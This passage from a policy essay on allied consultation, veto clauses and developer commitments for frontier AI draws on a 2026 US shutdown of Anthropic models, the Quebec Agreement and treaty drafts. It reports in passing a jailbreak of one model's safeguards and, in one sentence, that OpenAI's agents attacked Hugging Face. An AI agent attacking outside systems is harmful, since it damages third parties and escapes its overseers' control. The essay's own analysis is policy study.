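The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It applied to citizens of every foreign country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that this included citizens of close allies, many of which already relied on Mythos.

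No ally appears to have had advance notice. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos and lost it within days of getting the offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two days after the order, the European Commission was still working out what it meant for European users. Its spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to CNA's *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost Fable 5 without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

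On 16 June a White House official told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". That may well have been true by then, but it doesn't show that the team communicated with any allies before the order.

Britain had more to contribute than most allies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had received both models before their release. One of AISI's testers wrote on 9 June, in a post quoted by The Stack, that they had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, within a few hours. AISI therefore had first-hand evidence on the question that worried Washington, and could have helped American officials judge how serious the flaw was and whether a narrower measure would be enough.

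### Whether anyone had to ask

The US government probably didn't break any consultation duty. The American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 on testing models together and sharing information. In September 2025, the two governments signed a non-binding technology agreement that also covers AI. Neither document requires one country to consult the other before restricting a model. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI is a set of voluntary guidelines for developers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, leaves each licensing decision to the national government.

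The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* likewise finds that the United States has built its own elaborate system of controls, while the allies have no shared equivalent. It proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over AI export controls. It also argues that the existing multilateral regimes are unlikely to do the job, because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly.

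The nearest thing to a duty to consult is the Three Wise Men's 70-year-old advice that NATO members consult each other early. It arguably applied, as a political commitment, because the order significantly affected several members and Britain's AI minister said that it had direct implications for defence. Any ally could also have called for talks under Article 4 by declaring its security under threat, but doing so over a software product would have looked excessive, and by then the order was in force.

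### Exemptions and "trusted partners"

Britain got no exemption from the order, and reports conflict on whether it asked for one. The Next Web reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". Another American official called any exemption, even for a G7 country, "completely illogical", in a New York Post story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's Russian-language report *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*.

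The other route was the plan for "trusted partners" that diplomats discussed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the G7 summit in Évian on 15 June. The partners could have been countries or companies. Lutnick used the phrase again in his letter to Anthropic of 26 June, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie 2026). The letter covered a list of specific entities, as well as the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House, so a Canadian engineer at one of them could use the model but the Canadian government could not.

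| Date | What changed | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for everyone | 0 |
| 26 June | Selected American organisations may use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public worldwide | 19 |

International partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. At the start of July, Anthropic was still working with the government on how to extend access to them. No scheme from the G7 talks had been announced by the time Washington lifted the controls.

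Access returned because the US government negotiated with Anthropic. Anthropic's representatives met Commerce Department officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 15 June. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited this work with "significant progress" on the risks (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, he lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. The allies' complaints may have helped, but none of the published conditions concerned the allies.

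### The case for acting first

American officials had serious reasons to move quickly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told them that Amazon researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. According to Mayer Brown, the feared capabilities were finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Fable 5 had been public for three days. If the officials were right, anyone who found the same way around the safeguards could immediately start attacking hospitals or banks, and allied countries were among the likely victims.

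Consulting a dozen governments would have taken time and let more people know about the jailbreak. There was also some logic in refusing to make exceptions, because if Britain had kept its access while the flaw remained, a hostile intelligence service could have used the model through an account in London. According to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem and that he had refused.

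Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that the government had described only a narrow jailbreak, that other public models could find the same simple flaws, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter calling for the restrictions to end because defenders were using the models too. Mayer Brown raises a legal doubt about one of the rules behind the order, which concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. No earlier order had used that rule to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

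Restricting access by nationality was also a strange way to contain a jailbreak. The order as written would have left the flawed model available to every American, including criminals. It worked as an emergency shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Washington could also have contacted its closest allies without much delay, since one call to AISI would have brought in people who already had their own jailbreak.

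The security argument is a good reason to shut the model down before holding long talks, but a weaker reason to leave allies uninformed. It also doesn't explain why allies were still outside the arrangement two weeks later, when American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

### Consulting after the decision

In the earlier invented example, a 30-day wait costs A $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm, $1.5 billion of it in A. Suppose A has decided against waiting but must first spend a week consulting B and C.

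A might learn something new by consulting B. B's security agency might know that most of B's banks run the same vulnerable software as A's. If A learned that the total harm would exceed about $6.7 billion, its own 30% share would be more than $2 billion and it would wait after all. A has reason to be sceptical, because B loses nothing from the delay and would gladly exaggerate the harm. Evidence that A's own experts can check, such as a jailbreak they can reproduce, should count for more than a diplomat's warning.

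The week of delay also has value in itself. Suppose it gives all three countries time to fix their most exposed systems, which prevents a fifth of the harm, or $1 billion. If the cost of delay grows evenly, a week costs A and D about $0.47 billion. The three countries together gain more than they lose, even though A never changes its mind. A would not have offered the week voluntarily, because its own share of the benefit is only $0.3 billion.

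B and C can also make it more expensive for A to ignore them. If going ahead over their objections costs A an amount K in lost cooperation or trade, A waits when

sH + K > G

Here K has to exceed $0.5 billion. Consultation can raise K by making the objections explicit and public before A acts, so that A can't later claim it didn't know about them. The size of K depends mostly on what A needs from the others. In 1956 Britain went to war without consulting the United States, whose money it needed, so K was enormous.

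In June 2026, by contrast, allies depended on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of having only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider. Allies can reduce this dependence over time by paying for their own models, but not during a crisis.

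Events in September support Leicht's view. The US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month to vetted American organisations without giving AISI early access, though AISI had received OpenAI's Astra before its release. British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it. If AISI sees fewer models in advance, Britain will have less to offer in any future consultation.

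An AI agreement could make an exception for real emergencies without letting A alone decide when it applies. A could cut off a model at once, but would have to tell B and C within hours why it could not wait, and start consultations within 48 hours. If A later exempted its own organisations, comparable organisations in B and C would be eligible on the same terms. The exception would not cover planned releases.

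Under the 48-hour rule, consultations with the allies would have begun by the evening of Sunday 14 June, only a day before Lutnick discussed the matter with them over dinner in Évian. Equal treatment would have made a bigger difference, because British banks and power companies that met the same security conditions as American ones could have regained access to Mythos 5 at the same time, on 26 June.

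## Joint-decision clauses

A joint-decision clause gives the other parties the right to refuse a proposed action, which a consultation duty does not. Britain gained that right over the use of the American atomic bomb in 1943. It exercised the right once, when it consented to the bomb's use against Japan, and gave it up less than five years after gaining it.

### What Roosevelt and Churchill signed

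British scientists did much of the early research on the atomic bomb, but wartime Britain couldn't afford the factories to make one, while the United States could. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill settled the terms of their cooperation in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and not to give third parties any information about it except by mutual consent.

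The consent clause covers only the bomb's use, so Britain had no say over whether the United States built it, tested it or made more. The text sets no deadline for an answer, no end date and no consequence for a breach, and it doesn't specify who gives consent or how. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian could settle questions of interpretation, under the control of their governments, but Canada had no right to refuse consent.

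In return, Britain let the president decide its share of any postwar industrial and commercial benefits. The agreement also promised a full exchange of scientific research but not of engineering, since information about large plants depended on special arrangements. This limit mattered after the war, when Britain wanted to build its own plants.

### The consent of July 1945

Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, reconstructs how Britain gave its consent.

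| Date in 1945 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the committee, tells London that the Americans will soon need an answer |
| 2 May | Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, asks Churchill for his comments |
| 21 May | Churchill replies, and Anderson drafts instructions for Wilson |
| 18 June | Churchill returns the draft with minor changes |
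| 1 July | Churchill initials the final version |
| 4 July | The committee records Britain's agreement |

Anderson was waiting for Churchill for 47 of those 65 days. The little they discussed concerned the proper form for the consent. The minute of 4 July, dated 12 days before the first test, names Japan as the target but does not name a city, limit the number of bombs or require that anyone be warned.

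Few people in London could have objected, because Churchill had kept the atomic bomb secret from most of the cabinet and the military chiefs. When Anderson asked him in 1944 to inform more of them, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister 11 days before Hiroshima, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

The few who knew had doubts. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative and raised the possibility of giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wrote in March 1945 that Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate, but he was sure the Americans would propose something themselves before using the bomb. A year earlier, Anderson and his colleagues had pressed Churchill to consider international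 control of the weapon. They arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to make the case in person, but Churchill barely let him speak.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought that the country was too weak to do anything else and that it hoped to earn American cooperation after the war. Others, such as Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks Churchill didn't understand what the bomb was until 22 July, when he received the full report of the test. The slow replies support Hymans's view, since Churchill would probably have answered sooner if he had expected a decisive weapon.

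Hymans judges that Britain still had considerable leverage in the spring and summer of 1944, when American thinking was unsettled. If he is right, Britain missed an opportunity. But he finds it hard to imagine that Britain could simply have vetoed the bomb's use against Japan if the Americans were determined to use it.

The clause led the Americans to ask for Britain's consent, which the notes with Japan never did. But asking did not constrain them, because they expected Britain to agree and had no bomb to drop before the middle of July. The clause was never tested in the sense used here, because Britain never refused something that Washington wanted to do.

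### What Congress thought of it

Roosevelt had not told Congress about the agreement, and Congress learned of the promise only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Two powerful Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were upset. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense* records that they raised it at a meeting on how the atomic agreements with Britain affected the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe. Britain badly needed that aid, which the administration could not provide without the senators' votes.

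At the meeting, Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained that the clause came partly from British fears about what would follow if the United States used the bomb in a European war. The senators were not persuaded. Jessup and Arneson (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, report that members of the congressional atomic committee were "very disturbed" and pressed the administration to get rid of the provision.

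A president who secretly gives a foreign government a veto gets no help defending it once it becomes public. An AI agreement would face the same problem if A's government promised B a veto over D's models without first getting its own legislature's support.

### Uranium for information

The administration already had other reasons to renegotiate. In November 1945, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee thought this covered help with the plutonium reactors Britain wanted to build. Truman replied that the memorandum covered only basic science and he would not have signed it otherwise. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained most, and much less on anything that mainly helped Britain.

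Britain had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split all new ore equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its share piled up while the American programme ran short of ore.

Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, lists what Washington wanted when it reopened the talks in November 1947: to dispose of the British stockpile and limit what Britain could store in future, to get more of the ore from the Belgian Congo, to have British support in obtaining uranium from South Africa, and to "tidy up the war-time agreements". The last aim included ending the consent clause, which Jessup and Arneson call a "salient objective" of the talks.

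The modus vivendi (a working arrangement) of 7 January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement, and its promise about using the bomb lapsed. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed very little. The exchange disappointed Britain. Over the following years, the United States consistently obtained most of the available ore, and British stocks shrank to the country's current needs. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a breakdown of cooperation and new talks in 1949, which failed the following year amid the spy case of the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

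In this bargain, Britain gave up a veto that it probably could not have enforced, since the Americans no longer needed British help to drop a bomb. It also escaped the clause that left its commercial rights to the president. The ore was the more valuable concession, because Britain had it and could have refused to hand it over. Britain therefore still had some leverage in 1947, and its government used it to get technical information instead of keeping a say over the bomb.

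Two heads of government created the veto in a signed agreement, but a less formal arrangement, the modus vivendi, ended it. A State Department briefing described the modus vivendi as an informal, interim committee minute that did not need the Senate's approval. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that it was not a formal agreement between governments, though nobody had ever formally terminated it (Hansard, 1984). A veto therefore lasts only as long as its holder is willing to keep it, and the holder can bargain it away informally.

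### A promise that lasted a day

On 30 November 1950, with Chinese troops driving back UN forces in Korea, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the atomic bomb against China. Attlee flew to Washington. American officials expected him to ask for consultation and probably for a veto. In their position paper, they recommended that Truman stress his desire to coordinate with the British but make no commitment that would restrict American action.

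On 7 December, after a private talk with Attlee, Truman told the meeting that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, which was further than his advisers wanted him to go. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a promise would not make a man's word any better. Philip Jessup, an American diplomat, wrote a note of the exchange and marked it as the only copy.

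The next day Truman left the talks briefly to work on the communiqué with his advisers. Lovett, by now at the Pentagon, reminded them how Congress had reacted to the Quebec clause. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic specialist, drafted two sentences, which the British accepted. In them Truman hoped the world would never need the bomb and expressed his "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation.

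American officials then found that the British minutes still contained the promise to consult. They argued that the British should delete it because Truman had corrected himself. The British refused to change their own file copy but removed the passage from the copy they exchanged with Washington. Arneson told the British embassy that the American position was the text of the communiqué, "no more and no less".

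| Date | What Washington owed Britain before using the bomb | Form |
|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | To obtain its consent | Signed secret agreement |
| January 1948 | Nothing | Committee minute |
| 7 December 1950 | To consult it | Spoken promise |
| 8 December 1950 | Nothing, though Truman wished to keep it informed | Public communiqué |

The last entry is weaker than a notification duty, since a president who wishes to keep someone informed has not promised to do it.

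In 1943 the United States wanted British scientists and Britain wanted American factories. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and Britain had none. Britain still relied on American protection and money, while the United States could use the bomb without British scientists. But the Americans could not easily replace British airfields, which their bombers had used since the Berlin crisis of 1948 and which were much closer to the Soviet Union than any in the United States.

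### Consent over land and over a missile

The airfields gave Britain a new claim to be consulted, but they also made it an obvious target after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the autumn of 1951 the British and American governments agreed on wording that made the use of the bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time. The wording was made public in the communiqué of January 1952, after Churchill had returned to power.

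This right was much narrower than the one Britain had lost. It didn't cover a bomber that took off from Nebraska, or an aircraft carrier. The wording also left unclear what counted as using a base. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces in Britain without a joint decision, presumably reasoning that preparing an aircraft for war is not the same as using it.

But a requirement for consent to use a base was also much harder to bypass. The United States could ignore the Quebec promise without using anything British, whereas flying from a British airfield against Britain's wishes would put every American base there at risk.

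In April 1986 President Ronald Reagan asked Thatcher for permission to attack Libya with F-111 bombers based in England. She questioned him about the targets before agreeing. France and Spain refused to let the aircraft cross their territory, but this did not stop the raid. The pilots flew around both countries, which added more than a thousand miles each way. If Thatcher had also refused, Reagan could still have used the navy's carriers, which took part in the raid, but he would have had a smaller force.

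The Thor missiles went further by building the joint decision into the launch controls. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 of these missiles, which had American nuclear warheads. The two governments had agreed that any launch would be a joint decision. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire a working nuclear missile without the other's officer.

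A second key solves the main weakness of the clause with Japan, which was that Washington could avoid consulting by not asking. A Thor crew that acted without the other country's consent could not both launch the missile and detonate its warhead. The British officer also had to act at the moment of launch, so general consent given weeks earlier was not enough. The arrangement still had limits, because soldiers can overpower an officer and Britain's key controlled only 60 missiles out of a much larger American arsenal.

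Such physical control can also be expensive. In the early 1980s, when the United States was about to base cruise missiles in Britain, Thatcher's critics demanded a second key. Her government replied that Britain would have had to buy the missiles to get one, and that the promise of a joint decision was enough. The missiles arrived in 1983 without a British key.

An AI model is harder to control in this way than a missile, because D can copy it. If B holds a key to one data centre, D can run the model in another. Some people have proposed building keys into AI chips to address this, but neither of the two schemes below relies on such keys to settle who decides.

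### Two vetoes in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI gives the most power to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China and which can admit more. The Council takes every "proactive" decision by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical agency that runs the treaty day to day.

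The effect of a veto depends on which rule applies when the parties can't agree. The draft bans large training runs from the start, so a deadlock over allowing them keeps the ban in place. But a deadlock over tightening the rules helps the party that wants to continue development. For example, if engineers found a much more efficient way to train models, an emergency cut in the compute thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval alone.

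When every member of a council has a veto, a smaller council reaches agreement more easily. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently approves a sensible change 80% of the time. A council of two would then approve it 64% of the time, and a council of five 33%. Scher and colleagues keep the number of vetoes low for this reason.

The draft also requires joint consent for individual training runs. Before any run between its two compute thresholds, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes. This is far better designed than the Quebec clause, because the inspectors see the code and data first and consent to one particular run before the model exists. The draft concentrates on training on the view that controlling a dangerous model after training would take much more intrusive measures.

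Once an American training run starts, China has less power to stop it, because its inspector has already signed. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities during the run, the technical agency can order a pause, but the United States can veto the agency's decisions, apparently including that one. The same article makes the Council responsible for approving challenge inspections, which a party can request when it suspects cheating. Read literally, the consensus rule would let the suspected party block the inspection. Drafters could fix both problems by suspending a member's veto when the decision concerns its own territory.

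China is probably the weaker party, but if the United States broke the agreement, China would be in a much better position than Britain was after the Second World War. It would still have its own chips, researchers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, whereas Britain took seven years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. A country that can resume the race within months can threaten to do so without relying on anyone's good faith, although a six-month gap could still be decisive if AI starts to speed up AI research.

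Every other country would be in Canada's position of 1943, or a slightly worse one. The Council may invite other countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. If France joined, Mistral would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run, while American and Chinese runs would not need a French signature. In return, France would get access to chips that the coalition denies to outsiders, and protection from a danger that it could not prevent alone. These benefits may well justify joining, even though France would not be a party to any joint decision.

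### Belfield's partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would buy the most advanced chips and train frontier models on behalf of its members. He reasons that the United States may want its allies and companies to share the cost if one training run needs a computing cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

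He considers three ways for the members to decide: unanimity, a simple majority, or votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects Washington to reject all three because they risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult the others. Allies would then be owed notification or consultation but would have no joint-decision clause.

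The other members would be protected by their right to leave. Belfield argues that this would force the United States to act in a way that most of them more or less accepted. The threat to leave is somewhat credible. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea and Japan supply other parts of the chain. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. In principle, these countries could build a rival project together, but Belfield doubts it because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence.

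Belfield contrasts the partnership with the wartime atomic project, in which, he writes, allies had no part in decisions. This is formally wrong, because the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto, but it is close to the truth in practice. That makes the comparison less reassuring for his own proposal. Britain had a signed right of consent and still ended up with only a president's wish to keep it informed, and the allies in Belfield's proposal would begin with less than Britain had.

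The location of the computers makes this worse. Belfield puts the main clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies. That is sensible for stopping foreign spies, but it also leaves the finished model on American soil, where no ally can physically stop the US government from using it.

The partnership could give allies remote access to the model on the central cluster, or it could send copies to licensed organisations in each member country. Washington could cut off remote access in an afternoon, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A copy in London would keep working, but it would not let Britain stop an American release. Allies who want both access and a say in releases would therefore have to negotiate for them separately.

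The partnership does have one advantage over the Quebec Agreement, in that it would need the Dutch and Taiwanese contributions again for every generation of models. Belfield expects it to proceed in stages, with a new cluster and a new training run every one to two years, and each stage needs more money and new chips. Britain, by contrast, handed over its knowledge of the bomb early in the war and could not take it back.

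### What an ally can withhold, and when

Suppose B vetoes a release and A is tempted to go ahead anyway. In the earlier example, where a 30-day wait costs A $2 billion, B must be able to impose an expected cost of more than $0.5 billion on A to make it wait.

If B supplies chip-making machines that A needs for its next model, withdrawing them might delay that model by three months. At $2 billion a month, the delay would cost A $6 billion. A would then respect the veto even if it thought B was only 10% likely to carry out the threat, since its expected loss would be $0.6 billion.

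Now suppose A has stockpiled spare parts and found a second supplier, so B's withdrawal delays it by only a week. A loses about $0.47 billion, which is not quite enough even if B is certain to withdraw. A government that expects a quarrel therefore has good reason to stockpile first. The United States did something similar in 1948, when one agreement secured it more uranium and released it from the consent clause.

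B's threat also has a weakness, because B would withdraw only after D had released the model, and withdrawing would not undo the harm. B would be hurting its own exporters mainly to make A take it more seriously next time. In 1947 the British could have kept their ore, but they were asking the same Congress for aid.

Control of territory can give B leverage here, as it did with the bomber bases. If data centres in B provided 40% of the computing power that D needs to serve its customers, B's refusal to run the new model there would cost D about $0.8 billion in sales over the 30 days, assuming D couldn't find other computers in time. A would then do better to wait. This works only if B's share exceeds 25%. Even then, D could use the model internally on computers in A, just as Reagan could have used his carriers without the bases.

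B should also avoid consenting the way Churchill did. The clause could make consent valid only for one named version of a model, only after B has seen the test results, and only for uses B has approved. If D later trained the model further or opened it to the public after a limited preview, A would have to ask B again.

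## Binding the developers

If state B refuses to let state A release a model, the refusal binds A but not the model's developer, which is not a party to the treaty. To bind the developer, A can make its treaty obligation legally binding on the developer through an order, or the developer can make its own commitments.

### Orders from the state

A government has four main tools for making a developer carry out a treaty.

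| Tool | What A can do with it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Require every developer in A to report, wait or stop | The legislature has to pass it |
| Licence | Forbid a release until an agency approves it | Needs a statute and an agency that can judge the model |
| Export control | Keep the model from foreigners | Leaves use by A's own citizens alone |
| Contract | Attach conditions to a deal that D wants | Reaches only companies that want the deal |

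Ratifying a treaty doesn't always give a government any of these powers. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell the prisoner that he may have his consulate notified. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached this duty towards 51 Mexicans and had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the judgment created an international obligation. But because Congress had passed no law to carry out the judgment, the Court held that neither it nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed José Medellín that August.

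D's lawyers could use the same argument. If A promised B and C a 30-day standstill but its legislature did not write the promise into law, a minister's letter telling D to wait might be no more binding than Bush's order was in Texas.

The United States would have had this problem in 2026. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Two days later, Washington used export controls to act against two of his company's models. At the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress for a law allowing the government to stop a release.

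A new federal law could also take powers away. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports a comprehensive federal framework that would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress replaced the reporting laws of California and New York with weaker ones, the federal government would have less information to pass on to B and C than it has now.

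Contracts and similar deals already cover some of the developers' safety decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from it about such decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI made decisions of this type before and after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training. The attorneys general can press OpenAI on its commitments, but foreign governments can't, because OpenAI didn't make those commitments to them.

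### When the work moves abroad

In October 2003, officials found centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme on a German ship, the *BBC China*. A Malaysian company had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The company said it had not known what they were for. Malaysia had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, but it had no law controlling the export of such parts, and it didn't prosecute the company. Malaysia passed such a law in 2010.

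A developer could also train its models in a country with few rules. The trigger in the A-B-C clause is a model "made in A". If D's subsidiary trains the next model in E, which has signed nothing, the clause doesn't apply, even if the same engineers designed the model at headquarters in A.

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring each party to apply its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. But the rule covers only natural persons. The same rule in an AI agreement would cover an engineer from A who works in E but not the subsidiary that employs her, so a drafter should add companies that D controls. A could also license chip exports only to buyers who accept the same standstill.

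B can act without A's help by making its rules a condition of selling in B, as the EU does. D could respond by releasing the model everywhere except B. Banks in B would then face attackers who have the model, without being able to use it to find their own weaknesses.

### Promises that developers made alone

Developers had made several promises of their own before the debate of late 2026. The developer controlled the trigger for each one, at least at first.

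| Promise | Trigger | Who declares it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first | OpenAI | No known use |
| Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI attains AGI | OpenAI's board, subject to an expert panel from October 2025 | The companies removed most of its effect in April 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safeguards can't keep a model's risks below the company's own thresholds | Each company | Some signatories missed the deadline for publishing thresholds |
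| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |

The most generous promise was in OpenAI's Charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company feared a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

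OpenAI has to judge both parts of this condition, how close the rival is and whether its values are good enough. A company with investors has strong reasons to be sceptical about both. The rival has no right to demand help, and there is no deadline because OpenAI has promised to negotiate the details later. In November 2026 OpenAI described the future it wanted as "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). This doesn't contradict the Charter, but it is hard to imagine the same company stopping its own research to help Anthropic.

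OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft created the opposite incentive. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained it. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because Microsoft would then have lost its rights to the most valuable technology. Like state B in the earlier example, OpenAI had reason to declare too early. The two companies reportedly agreed in 2023 to tie AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, a criterion that is unrelated to danger but that an accountant can check.

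When the companies added the expert panel in October 2025, they also made less depend on its finding by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would still end once the panel had verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI would instead pay a share of its revenue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a licence until 2032 that is no longer exclusive. The panel now has little left to decide, because the parties bargained the clause away before anyone had used it, as Britain did with its veto over the bomb.

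### Seoul and the dropped pledge

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These commitments are political, and each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own models against them and judges its own safeguards. The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and outsiders could check whether they had done so.

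In an update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a committee of its board could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. This is more useful than a promise with no mechanism because it specifies who can delay a release, although those people are OpenAI's own directors.

Anthropic had gone further than most signatories. In its 2023 scaling policy, it pledged to pause training of more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training would not have helped anyone. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the next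 year's frontier models.

This reasoning may be right, but the original pledge was meant for just such a situation. A developer would lose the most by pausing when rivals were close behind, which is also when it has the most reason to cut corners. With the second condition, the pledge now applies only when the developer would lose relatively little by pausing.

OpenAI's safety framework has had a similar exception since 2025. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt such exceptions, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

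Using the earlier invented numbers, suppose a 30-day wait costs D $1.6 billion and prevents $5 billion in harm, of which D would bear $0.5 billion. D releases at once. But most of D's cost comes from customers who move to a rival in the meantime. If the rivals wait as well, those customers stay, and D might lose only $0.4 billion. D would then rather wait, even though it still counts only its own losses.

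### Coordinated pausing

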